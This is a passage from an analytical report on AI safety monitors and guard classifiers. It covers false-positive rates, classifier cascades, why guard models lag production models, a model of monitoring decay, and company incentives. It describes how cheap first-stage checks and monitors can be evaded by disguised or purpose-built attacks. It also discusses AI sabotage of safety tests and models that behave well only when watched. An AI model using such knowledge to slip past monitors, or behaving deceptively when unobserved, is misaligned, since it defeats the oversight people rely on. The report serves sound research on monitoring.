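Some monitors cannot reach a low false-positive rate at any threshold. Pramod and colleagues asked monitors to score transcripts for suspicion from 1 to 10. If a monitor gives the top score to 5% of harmless transcripts, any threshold that flags anything will also flag those transcripts. One of their monitors, which judged the content of the whole conversation, could not get its false-positive rate below 63% on transcripts with planted instructions.

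How often Anthropic's classifiers refuse depends heavily on the threshold. The 2025 system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, while the 2026 system refused 0.05% of traffic. At 100 million exchanges a day, that would be 380,000 refusals versus 50,000. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design with a threshold set for few refusals, it refused only 0.073%. Most of the drop in refusals therefore seems to come from the threshold rather than the new design.

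A more capable monitor can reduce false alarms without missing more attacks, though not reliably. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of older and newer, or smaller and larger, general-purpose models as jailbreak detectors. The newer or larger model wrongly flagged fewer harmless prompts in five pairs, but in three of those it also caught fewer attacks. In one of the better cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a false-positive rate of 14.4%, against 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, with about the same detection rate.

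### Cascades

A cascade is meant to match a strong model's accuracy while using little more compute than a weak model. A check that needs little compute screens every case and passes the suspicious or difficult ones to a check that needs more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, whose first layer used little compute and quickly rejected most of the negative examples.

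If C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two checks per case, and f is the share of cases that the first passes on, then

total cost = C₁ + f × C₂.

In Anthropic's cascade of two classifiers, the small one cost about a third as much to run as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. Together they cost 43% (0.33 + 0.10) as much as running the large classifier on everything. Most of that was for the small classifier, because it read all the traffic. A probe costs almost nothing to run. When a probe replaced the small classifier and passed on 5.5% of traffic, the total fell to about 5.5%, roughly an eighth of the previous cost.

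*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a different way to choose which cases to pass on. It pairs Llama Guard 3 1B with the 8B version, which has about eight times as many parameters. In only about 5% of cases on one test set, the large model was right and the small one was wrong. A system that picked out exactly those cases would have beaten both models.

To decide which cases to send to the large model, the researchers ran both models on labelled examples. They marked an example "hard" if the small model was wrong and the large one right, and "easy" otherwise. They then trained a router, a small neural network that predicts from the small model's internal representation of a text whether it is easy or hard. The router keeps the small model's answer on easy cases and sends hard ones to the large model. Sending the cases where the small model is unsure works less well, because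 its uncertainty doesn't indicate whether the large model would do better.

Across six test sets, the router sent 19.7% of cases to the large model. SafeRoute's average F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.755, compared with 0.672 for the small model alone and about 0.75 for the large model alone. On the largest test set, SafeRoute took 75 seconds, about half the large model's 149, while the small model took 33. The researchers published these corrected figures after finding a formatting error in their code. SafeRoute still fell well short of perfect routing, scoring 0.731 on the test set above, against 0.815 for a system that always chose correctly.

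Every cascade is limited by its first check, because the second receives only the cases that the first passes on. In a design like Anthropic's, where only flagged cases move forward, the two checks' recalls multiply, as they do across the stages of its offline pipeline. If the first check catches 95% of harmful cases, even a perfect second check leaves overall recall at 95%. If an attacker finds a disguise that halves the first check's recall, overall recall falls below 50% however strong the second model is. SafeRoute can correct some of the small model's misses, because its router may pass on a case that the small model labels safe, but it can't correct those that the router classifies as easy.

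Cunningham and colleagues raised this concern about their own early cascades. A cheap first stage cut costs more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy on a fixed set of attacks, but nobody had yet attacked those cascades directly. Later tests of the two-classifier version were fairly reassuring, as attackers in Anthropic's bounty programme found vulnerabilities at about the same rate as against the single exchange classifier. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, though they used automated tools and considerable effort. For a determined attacker, the capability gap that matters most may therefore be the one between the production model and the cheapest check in the cascade.

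### Small classifiers against large models

In 2025, the evidence suggested that small monitors were less accurate than large ones. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) found that capable general-purpose models, given very simple prompts, consistently beat specialised commercial products at detecting misuse. None of the five products tested was good enough for high-stakes use.

The follow-up, BELLS-O, found more mixed results with newer systems. For ordinary harmful prompts, the specialised Qwen3Guard 8B detected 94.9% and the general-purpose gpt-oss-120b, which has about fifteen times as many parameters, detected 93.5%. The difference was not statistically significant. As a class, the specialised systems were about five times faster. They also did better on prompt injection, where PIGuard detected 92.1% of attacks and no general-purpose model exceeded 69.2%, but the researchers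 had asked the general-purpose models to look for harm rather than for injected instructions.

The result reversed on jailbreaks, where specialised detectors tended to react to the form of a prompt and so flagged harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. Their median false-positive rate on such requests was 50.4%, compared with 14.2% for general-purpose models. Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but wrongly flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. A small classifier seems to do well when the harm fits a stable list of categories and the user states it plainly, and worse when the user disguises it.

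Benchmarks like BELLS-O leave out much of what a deployed monitor has to handle. BELLS-O has no multi-turn attacks, agent tasks or real traffic. Its set of ordinary prompts excludes borderline cases and contains 1,100 harmful prompts but only 300 harmless ones. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300, but a monitor with a true false-positive rate of 1% would also flag none about one time in twenty. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean a million false alarms a day. Results on this benchmark therefore can't show whether a large company could use a monitor or whether its false alarms would overwhelm the company's reviewers.

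A larger monitor helps more against some attacks on agents than others. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors built on models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, measuring how reliably each ranked a harmful agent transcript above a harmless one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Even the smallest model scored at least 0.90 when a harmful goal was split into innocent-looking requests. But when the attack used planted instructions, the best-performing type of monitor scored 0.98 with the largest model and 0.81 with the smallest.

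Cheap monitors fall further behind stronger ones when attackers know about the monitor. Ferrao and Kumar's 27-billion-parameter monitor matched the strongest reasoning monitor on six standard benchmarks at 1/229 of the cost. But on attacks that researchers had built to evade monitors, it and the other cheap monitors did far worse than the strongest model Ferrao and Kumar tested.

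## Why are safety components replaced more slowly than models?

A company might keep the same safety classifier for two years because replacing it takes a lot of work. The developer has to label examples, reset thresholds, measure what the new version misses and persuade customers to switch, then repeat much of this for the next version. Running costs don't explain the delay, because a newer small model can cost less to run than an old one. People also know more about how an older check behaves, which is a good reason to keep it.

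### Public guard models since 2024

OpenAI's free moderation service shows how slow replacement can be. Developers send it text or images, and it returns a score for each of 13 categories of harm, such as harassment. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), the current model, omni-moderation, came out on 26 September 2024 and is based on GPT-4o. The previous model had a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, three years earlier.

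In May 2026, OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page still listed only the September 2024 version. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists GPT-5.4 in March 2026, GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-5.6 in July, but no new moderation model between mid-January and 7 August. OpenAI's moderation guide now pairs omni-moderation with GPT-6.2 Astra, a November 2026 model. Unless OpenAI has changed the model behind omni-moderation since August, the classifier is about 26 months older than the model whose answers it scores. It may also outlast its base model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI plans to shut down for developers in January 2027. OpenAI has announced no end date for omni-moderation.

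Meta released the first three versions of its guard model, Llama Guard, in December 2023, April 2024 and July 2024. The fourth took another nine months. NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025) dates it to 29 April 2025 and explains that Meta made it by cutting parts out of Llama 4 Scout, which was then less than a month old. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* calls Llama Guard 4 "our latest safeguard model", and Meta appears not to have released a fifth version. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models on 12 October 2026, more than 17 months after Llama Guard 4.

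The table covers the main public guard models up to the end of 2025. The last column gives each model's age, even if its developer has since released a newer one.

| Guard model | Released | Base model, and its age at that point | Developer's best model at the time | Age in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B, new | Llama 3.1 405B | 28 months |
| Google's ShieldGemma | July 2024 | Gemma 2, 1 month | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28 months |
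| OpenAI's omni-moderation | September 2024 | GPT-4o, 4 months | o1-preview | 26 months |
| Google's ShieldGemma 2 (images only) | March 2025 | Gemma 3, new | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 21 months |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, under 1 month | Llama 4 Maverick | 19 months |
| Qwen3Guard | September 2025 | Qwen3, 5 months | Qwen3-Max | 14 months |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard | October 2025 | gpt-oss, 3 months | GPT-5 | 13 months |
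| Nvidia's Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | November 2025 | Gemma 3 4B, 8 months | Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra | 12 to 13 months |

Most of these guard models were built on fairly recent base models. They were much smaller than their developers' best models from the start, but most of the age gap developed while they were in service.

Companies are still releasing new guard models. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* presents a 3-billion-parameter classifier that outperforms models up to seven times its size. In October 2026, Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak announced a 1.7-billion-parameter model in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*. OpenAI released a new tool for detecting child sexual abuse material in November. Developers can therefore find a recent classifier, but it may come from a different company and use different categories.

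Public releases also don't fully show which safety components companies use themselves. Meta, for example, can run private checks on Muse Wonder because it offers the model through its own servers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI uses classifiers like those in its moderation service to pick out conversations about biology or self-harm, and a private reasoning model then reviews those conversations.

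### What a replacement involves

A conventional classifier learns from examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and has to infer the rules from those labels because it isn't given the written policy. OpenAI says that building one takes thousands of hand-picked examples and that any policy change requires retraining. The examples can greatly affect performance. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* reports that adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised an earlier version of its moderation model from 0.417 to 0.551 on hateful content, where a score of 1 means catching everything with no false alarms.

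A developer that only wants a newer base model for its guard model can reuse its old labels. For its 2025 guard model, Nvidia took existing labelled datasets and had another model, Qwen3-32B, write reasons for the labels (*Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B*). Developers need new labels when the policy changes or when production models start doing something the old examples don't cover, such as running long agent tasks.

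A developer who replaces a safety classifier also has to reset the thresholds. Suppose a forum blocks any post that scores above 0.8 for violence. If a new classifier gives the same posts higher scores, the forum will block more of them without having changed its rules. OpenAI tells customers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and that they may need to recalibrate policies based on its scores. In 2024 it said it had calibrated the scores, so that about 80% of posts scoring 0.8 should break the rules, and that scores would be more consistent across future versions.

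Calibration helps, but it depends on the mix of content. If half the posts in the calibration data are harmful, a score of 0.8 means the evidence favours harm by four to one. On a forum where only 1 post in 100 is harmful, the same evidence raises the odds of harm from 1:99 to 4:99, which is a probability of about 4%. Each customer therefore has to check its thresholds on its own traffic.

Recall is harder to measure when the harm is rare, because there are few real examples to test on. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, gives results for a monitor that ran on Opus 4.5 and looked for misaligned actions in Claude Code. The monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks, all 37 attacks in a set from the UK's AI Security Institute, 98% of another 46, and all five attacks that researchers had written into real transcripts.

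These samples leave a lot of room for error. A monitor that catches 37 out of 37 attacks could plausibly have a true recall of 92%, and one that catches five out of five could have a recall of 55%. A team would need about 1,200 attacks per monitor to tell 91% recall from 94% by the usual statistical standards, though fewer if it ran both monitors on the same attacks.

The tests used on monitors also become outdated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the tool results in the largest test set, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the institute's attacks. Both models were about a year old or more when Opus 4.6 came out. A company that moves its monitor to a new model but keeps testing it on attacks like these will learn little about how the monitor handles the latest production model. The evaluation, which Anthropic called an early pilot, did not test the filter that removed the monitor's false alarms.

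A new classifier can also be better on average but worse in some cases. When OpenAI replaced its moderation model in 2024, the new one scored 42% better on a test of 40 languages and improved in 98% of them, or all but about one. Developers look for such exceptions with a regression test, running both versions on the same content and examining where they disagree. If the old classifier catches 90 of 100 attacks and the new one catches 94, the new one may have gained eight and lost four, and an attacker could exploit those four.

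When two versions of a classifier disagree, the policy team has to help decide which is right. Old labels may not resolve the disagreement, because the policy may have changed since they were written. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on examples it had published in 2022, it had to adapt one of its current policies because the rules had changed since then. A new classifier can therefore look worse on old labels even if it follows the current policy perfectly.

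Some newer guard models avoid part of this work by reading the policy each time they classify something. In March 2026, OpenAI extended gpt-oss-safeguard to risks for teenagers by publishing policies written as prompts, without training a new model (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). This quickly widens the range of risks covered, but doesn't make the model more capable. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, and policy-reading models take more computing power to run.

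Finally, customers have to switch to the new version. Many pin a version, which means their software keeps calling that version after a newer one comes out. OpenAI offers pinning so that "performance and behavior remain consistent". It kept its previous moderation models available until 27 October 2025, 13 months after releasing their replacement.

Developers can also be kept on an older guard model by other software that doesn't support the newer one. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library lets developers use many guard models through the same interface. According to its *Llama Guard* page, the library supports version 3 but "deliberately" not version 4, because version 4 needs image-processing software that the library doesn't include. Developers who rely on the library's Llama Guard option therefore get a guard model from 2024.

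However, an old check still needs to be retested when the production model changes, because it receives different text and actions and its measured recall may no longer hold. A company that leaves its classifier alone through three model releases has skipped three rounds of testing.

### The case for an older checker

When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 for hidden goals and other misaligned behaviour, it relied on Opus 4.5 and earlier Claude models to run and grade many of the tests. According to the sabotage report, Anthropic trusted these models mainly because people had spent dozens of hours reviewing their outputs. Opus 4.5 had also behaved as expected in real use, which gave Anthropic "some assurance" that it had not subtly sabotaged the tests. A new model has no record of real use, and people would have to review its outputs from scratch.

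A good record is weaker evidence against deliberate sabotage than against ordinary mistakes, because a model that misbehaved only when it was sure it wouldn't be caught would also have a good record. Anthropic accepts that this is possible in principle, but thinks it very unlikely that models at this level would become misaligned in that way without some earlier failures revealing it.

Anthropic also argues that Opus 4.6 is similar enough to Opus 4.5 for experience with one to be evidence about the other, which weakens the case for the older checker. If that is right, Opus 4.6 should be nearly as trustworthy a checker, and Anthropic would lose little by using it. The older model's record matters most when the new model differs greatly from it, but that is also when the older model is most likely to miss things because it is less capable. Anthropic would stop treating progress as gradual if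 a new model had at least five times as much reinforcement learning, or gains from pretraining equivalent to five times the computing.

Keeping an older checker also makes results comparable over time. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tracked individual models' scores across successive Anthropic model cards. Each card used a different judge, and later cards used newer versions of Petri, an automated auditing tool. The same model's score for misaligned behaviour tended to rise from card to card, although the model had not changed.

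EleutherAI concludes that newer audits find more. A stricter judge or harsher scenarios could produce the same pattern, so the pattern only modestly supports this conclusion. Either way, nobody can tell whether a new model is safer than an old one by comparing scores from two cards. Anthropic addresses this by rescoring several older models on each card. EleutherAI wants developers to also preserve old models, old audits and the settings in which people used the models, so researchers can run any audit on any model. A company that did this could replace its judge and still have a continuous record.

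### How far a monitor falls behind between replacements

Suppose a company replaces its monitor every T months, and that the monitor's base model is already b months old when it goes into service. The base model's age then rises from b to b + T before the next replacement, and averages

b + T/2.

If a monitor is replaced every 6 months and its base model is 2 months old at each replacement, the base model's age ranges from 2 to 8 months and averages 5. Anthropic has replaced the models behind its internal monitoring at about this pace. The monitoring ran on Opus 4.5 in early 2026, when that model was a little over two months old, and on Opus 4.6 and 4.8 by July.

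To turn age into a capability gap, suppose that the length of task the best models can complete doubles every d months. People usually measure this length by how long the task would take a skilled human. A monitor's base model that is a months old is then behind by a factor of

2^(a/d).

If the doubling time d is 4.2 months, the gap is 2^(5/4.2), or about 2.3-fold, when the monitor's model is at its average age of 5 months. The gap grows to 2^(8/4.2), or about 3.7-fold, just before that model is replaced at 8 months. When the production model can do a task that takes a person eight hours, the monitor's model can do one that takes a person about three and a half hours if it is at its average age, or just over two hours if it is about to be replaced.

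The table varies one assumption at a time. The three-to-seven-month range for the doubling time is the one EleutherAI uses for a related quantity, the amount of useful work AI does in building new AI.

| Replaced every | Base model's age at the start | Doubling time | Average age | Gap at average age | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months | 4.2 months | 5 months | 2.3-fold | 3.7-fold |
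| 3 months | 2 months | 4.2 months | 3.5 months | 1.8-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 12 months | 2 months | 4.2 months | 8 months | 3.7-fold | 10-fold |
| 6 months | 0 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 1.6-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 6 months | 2 months | 3 months | 5 months | 3.2-fold | 6.3-fold |
| 6 months | 2 months | 7 months | 5 months | 1.6-fold | 2.2-fold |

Using a base model that is one month newer lowers the average age as much as shortening the replacement cycle by two months, because the average age is b + T/2, where b is the base model's age at deployment and T is the length of the cycle. The base model also ages while the team validates the new monitor. If the cycle stays the same length, each extra month of testing adds a month to the average age and widens the gap by about 18%.

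The formula doesn't suit some checks. GPT-4o, which omni-moderation is built on, was about 30 months old when GPT-6.2 Astra came out, which would put omni-moderation behind by a factor of about 140. That figure is almost irrelevant to a classifier that decides whether a sentence is harassment, because the job doesn't get harder as models learn to complete longer tasks. It is more relevant to a monitor that has to work out whether a day's worth of an agent's code contains sabotage, though even there, recognising a harmful action may take less ability than carrying it out.

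The calculation also assumes smooth progress, without jumps like the one to Mythos Preview, and a monitor as large as the production model. If the monitor ran on a smaller model that could handle only half the task length of the best model released the same day, every gap in the table would double. The formula also leaves out coverage, thresholds and whether anyone can trust the monitor.

### EleutherAI's model of finding and fixing faults

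The replacement calculation treats a monitor as one object that a company replaces from time to time. EleutherAI instead models monitoring as a stock of monitors, audits, filters and corrected training data that loses value unless people keep adding to it. The model divides the AI labour used to build new AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Uncooperative work makes future systems harder to oversee or correct.

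Three quantities describe the state of oversight, each relative to the total amount of AI labour. Let b now stand for the faults that people have documented but not fixed, s for those they have fixed, and e for the ways of failing that monitoring doesn't cover. The shares of uncooperative behaviour that are observed and fixed are then

O_obs = (b + s) ÷ (b + s + e) and O_fix = s ÷ (b + s + e).

Documented faults are fixed at a rate ρ. EleutherAI estimated ρ from five Anthropic model cards, in which scores for known kinds of misbehaviour halved in about four months. Its central estimate is that AI labour doubles in about five months, so ρ is about 5/4, or 1.27 before rounding. When the stocks of fixed faults (s) and documented but unfixed faults (b) are stable, s = ρb, so 1.27/2.27, or 56%, of documented faults are fixed at any time. EleutherAI assumes that half of uncooperative behaviour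 is documented, so only about 28% of it has a working fix.

In the model, major releases are about six months apart. A known fault with a half-life of four months falls to about 35% of its original level by the next release. Developers therefore fix known faults faster than they release major models, but new models bring new faults.

Under the same equations, if a company adds no monitoring, the size of its monitoring relative to AI labour halves each time AI labour doubles. For example, if AI labour doubles every five months, monitoring shrinks to 2^(−6/5), or 44%, of its former relative size in six months. If monitoring covered half of uncooperative behaviour at the start, and new ways of failing grow as fast as AI labour, the covered share falls from 50% to 0.44/1.44, or about 30%.

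In EleutherAI's central case, uncooperative work rises from 5% of AI labour to about 25%, above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk. Tripling the effort on monitoring would keep the share below 10%, and so would fixing documented faults six times as fast. But even extremely fast fixing could not get the share below about 8%, because developers can only fix faults they have found. In this model, replacing monitors more often helps mainly if each new monitor finds faults that the last one missed.

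The 25% figure is too uncertain to rely on as a forecast. EleutherAI puts the documented share between 30% and 90%. It assumes that uncooperative work is twice as good at producing evasion as cooperative work is at producing monitoring, but says it has no strong reason to prefer a factor of two over a factor of ten. It also assumes that all misbehaviour can spread to later models, which is not true today. If only a tenth of misbehaviour could spread, uncooperative work would settle at about 1.5%. The four-month half-life comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and faults may disappear more slowly outside developers' tests.

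EleutherAI also suggests narrowing the gap by using older, better-proven models for AI development. A monitor built on a five-month-old base model would not lag behind a production model of the same age.

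## What incentives inside companies favour capability over monitoring?

AI companies gain revenue when their models improve, whereas a better monitor mostly prevents losses that might never have happened. The argument that monitors lag because of incentives, as well as cost and engineering, rests mainly on this difference. Much of the support for it comes from public facts about spending, incidents and competition. Using those facts to explain any particular weak monitor requires inference, because no company appears to have published a case where it turned down a better monitor to ship a model sooner.

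| Step in the argument | On public record | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| A better model earns visible revenue, while a better monitor prevents events nobody sees | Companies' revenue, and misses that went unnoticed for months | Managers therefore value monitors too little |
| False alarms produce complaints, and misses often produce no signal | Filters that blocked legitimate users, and filters that were off without anyone noticing | Teams loosen thresholds or ignore gaps as a result |
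| Competition sets release dates | Company leaders and staff who want everyone to slow down together | A launch date left a particular monitor unfinished |
| Staff and computing go first to the product | One company's estimate of its safety share, and a few staff accounts | Monitoring would have received more under other incentives |
| The company bears only part of the harm | AI agents that broke into other companies' systems | The company would have spent more if it had borne all of it |

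### Why good monitoring earns little credit

The research group Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion. When a company releases a new model, it can see within weeks whether customers spend more. A monitoring team has no comparable results to show. Suppose a company's agents attempt one seriously harmful action a year on average, and a new monitor raises the chance of catching it from 80% to 90%. Expected misses halve, from 0.2 a year to 0.1. But the old monitor would get through a year without a miss about 82% of the time, and the new one about 90%, so nobody could tell from a year without a miss which monitor the company had been running.

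The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out what this does to effort in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). An employee divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. In a simple version, let e_P and e_M be the effort that goes into the product and into monitoring, and w_P and w_M the reward for each unit. The effort costs the employee

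½e_P² + ½e_M² + k × e_P × e_M,

where k, between 0 and 1, is how far work on one task makes the other more of a burden. An employee who weighs reward against cost will put into monitoring

e_M = (w_M − k × w_P) ÷ (1 − k²).

If the rewards for product work and monitoring are both 1 and k is 0.5, effort on monitoring is 0.67. If the company raises the reward for product work to 1.5 and keeps the reward for monitoring at 1, effort on monitoring halves to 0.33. If it raises the reward for product work to 2, effort on monitoring falls to zero, even though the company does not penalise work on monitors.

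A team lead with one free engineer has to choose between moving the monitor to a newer model and making the agent fail less often on long coding tasks. The coding work will appear as a higher benchmark score on launch day, while the monitoring work will appear, if at all, as slightly better recall on synthetic attacks. Earlier sections showed how uncertain those recall figures are.

Paying people more for monitoring results doesn't fix this easily, because the results are so noisy that the company would largely be rewarding luck. Holmström and Milgrom suggest weakening the reward for the task that is easy to measure, or giving the two tasks to different people. A separate monitoring team with its own budget follows the second remedy. Zvi recalls Elon Musk's explanation of the opposite arrangement at xAI, which has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. In Holmström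 and Milgrom's model, effort shifts most easily towards the product under this arrangement, since every employee has both tasks and gets credit mainly for one.

The model leaves out people who work on safety because they care about it, and AI companies employ many such people. Holmström and Milgrom do allow for some willing, unrewarded effort. Motivated engineers can spend time on monitoring without being rewarded for it, but their team still has to compete with everyone else for the computing budget.

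### Who complains

In the earlier example of 100 million conversations a day, a classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate wrongly flagged about 100,000 conversations and missed 100 harmful ones. If the company blocks every flagged conversation and one in a thousand of the wrongly blocked users complains, the product manager receives about 100 complaints a day. The users in the 100 missed conversations got what they asked for, so they have no reason to complain.

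Some false alarms also send users to a rival's model. When Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, investigated an attack on its systems in July 2026, the safety filters on commercial models blocked its forensic analysis. Its staff turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run themselves. A filter that stops defenders from studying an attack does harm, so a manager who loosens its threshold after such a case may be right to do so. But the manager then has evidence only about false alarms, and none about how much misuse the looser filter will miss.

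Monitoring failures can go unnoticed for a long time, as with two gaps at Anthropic that produced no complaints. As rud.is points out, Anthropic had not noticed the eleven-month gap in its biological classifiers' coverage of contractors' conversations. When it disclosed the gap, it also raised its earlier rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Zvi highlights another case, in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation. Anthropic's routine checks did not reveal this, and the company found out only when an accident at OpenAI prompted it to review its old transcripts.

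### Getting used to gaps

People can also accept a weak monitor without ever weighing safety against revenue. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. On earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas was eroding the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Each time, they analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and approved the next flight, and the shuttle came back safely. They came to expect damage they had once considered a fault, which Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. Production pressure had shaped what NASA regarded as normal, but in Vaughan's account the managers were following their rules and did not knowingly gamble with lives.

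A company could treat a monitor in the same way. Suppose it launches a browser-controlling agent before its monitor can read browser sessions. It records an exception and plans to close the gap next quarter. Nothing seems to go wrong, so the next launch goes ahead with a similar exception and less discussion.

The quiet launches are almost worthless as evidence that the gap in monitoring is safe, because the gap makes harm less likely to be noticed. Suppose managers think it equally likely that a launch like this carries a 1% or a 10% chance of serious harm. If they would notice any harm, five quiet launches lower the probability of the 10% figure from 50% to 38%. If they would notice only one harmful event in five, that probability falls only to 48%. NASA's engineers had one advantage, which was that they could take the boosters apart after each flight and inspect the damage.

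In the closest documented parallel, Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. Zvi predicts a similar pattern for the thresholds companies set for dangerous capabilities. If a model technically crosses one but seems harmless, Zvi expects the company to change the threshold or find another way round it. Zvi also expects companies to act if a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far. This is one close reader's forecast, and it concerns release rules more than monitors.

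### Many small savings

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how an organisation moves over time within three limits. If it crosses the first, it goes out of business. If it crosses the second, its staff have more work than they can handle, and if it crosses the third, it has accidents. Managers push away from the financial limit and staff push away from the workload limit, so both push the organisation towards accidents. People notice costs and workload every day, but they often discover the safety limit only by crossing it.

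Rasmussen thought that several layers of defence could make this drift worse, because weakening one layer has no immediate effect while the others hold. Take a monitoring pipeline that covers 95% of activity, has 90% recall and passes on 90% of its correct flags to a human. It brings a harmful action to a person's attention 77% of the time. Then three teams each make a reasonable saving:

- The infrastructure team reduces coverage to 80% to free up computing.
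- The product team raises the threshold after complaints, which lowers recall to 80%.
- The reviewers, who have too many flags to read, tighten the filter so that it keeps 75% of the correct ones.

Each of these changes lowers the pipeline's overall detection by at most about a sixth, but together they lower it from 77% to 48%. If no team measures the whole pipeline, detection falls to 48% without anyone having decided to accept that rate.

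Rasmussen describes drift as a company moving towards the safety limit, but with AI the limit can also move towards the company. A team that leaves its monitor, thresholds and staffing unchanged will still lose some of its safety margin when a more capable model goes into use. Rasmussen did warn in general terms that technology was changing faster than management, and the skipped rounds of testing described in the last section are an example.

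The three theories explain how a company could end up with a lagging monitor without anyone wanting one. They fit the facts about monitors, but organisations with strong safety records also have budgets, complaints and quiet years. To show that one of the theories explains a real case, an investigator would need the meeting notes, the rejected requests and the reasons people gave at the time.

### Competition and release dates

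If one company delays a launch by a month to finish a monitor, it loses a month of sales and perhaps some customers. It loses far less if all its competitors delay for the same month. This is why many people in the industry ask for a collective slowdown. In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

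OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed tying the pace of capability development to monitoring. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a plan in which companies would each adopt common limits on capability and would not pass one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Under such a rule, an unfinished monitor would delay the launch, so the people who wanted the launch would have a reason to fund the monitor.

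*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic and Amodei's reply. Calvin complains that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. His list also includes a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei defends the policy change as necessary flexibility, and argues that Anthropic can raise industry standards far more effectively if it stays at the frontier.

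If that is right, falling behind harms safety as well as business, so even staff who care only about safety face pressure to launch on time. The strategy depends on rivals copying the good practices, and *Two Anthropics* questions whether they do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's, but they may have developed them independently under similar regulatory pressure, and rivals have less reason to copy a company once it competes seriously with them for revenue.

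The public statements are good evidence that leaders and staff feel competitive pressure. They are much weaker evidence about any particular monitor, because an executive who wants regulation or wants rivals to slow down also has reason to stress how hard it is to act alone.

### Where the computing and staff go

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (17 September 2026) gives the only published figure for safety's share of computing. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

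This figure covers all safety work in a single week of research computing, so it doesn't show the share that goes to monitoring. It includes a lot of research unrelated to monitors, and it probably leaves out the computing used to run classifiers on customers' conversations. The week also came before Anthropic disclosed that summer's break-ins and extended its offline monitoring.

The 6% also depends on what counts as safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to write a definition that would hold up even if companies relabelled their work to suit it. They accept that no definition can track exactly which work improves capabilities. For instance, a judge that detects an agent cutting corners can make the agent safer and also supply the training signal for a better product. They would rather count some harmless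 work as capabilities than let work that speeds up AI pass as something else. A company estimating its own safety share is tempted to do the opposite and count capabilities work as safety.

Epoch AI breaks Anthropic's 2025 costs into $4.1 billion of computing for research and development, $2.7 billion of computing to run models for customers, and $2.9 billion for staff. It doesn't list safety separately, but 6% of the research computing would have come to about $250 million, which is not a small sum. Whether that was too little depends on what additional computing would have achieved, which can't be determined from the share alone. A monitor may be short of good test cases or experienced reviewers instead.

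We can use the same accounts to estimate what thorough monitoring could cost. OpenAI's monitoring needs about 20% more computing, which the company won't charge customers for, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If Anthropic had paid 20% extra on everything it ran for customers in 2025, it would have spent another $540 million, and its gross margin would have fallen from 40% to 28%. This is a high estimate, because OpenAI applies the system to its riskiest work and other checks cost far less. But a finance department can see the drop in margin at once without seeing what the monitoring prevented.

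Figures for staff are even rougher. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which would mean a few hundred. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) uses companies' publications to measure effort. Publication counts will miss much of the work on monitors, because describing a monitor's weak points would help attackers.

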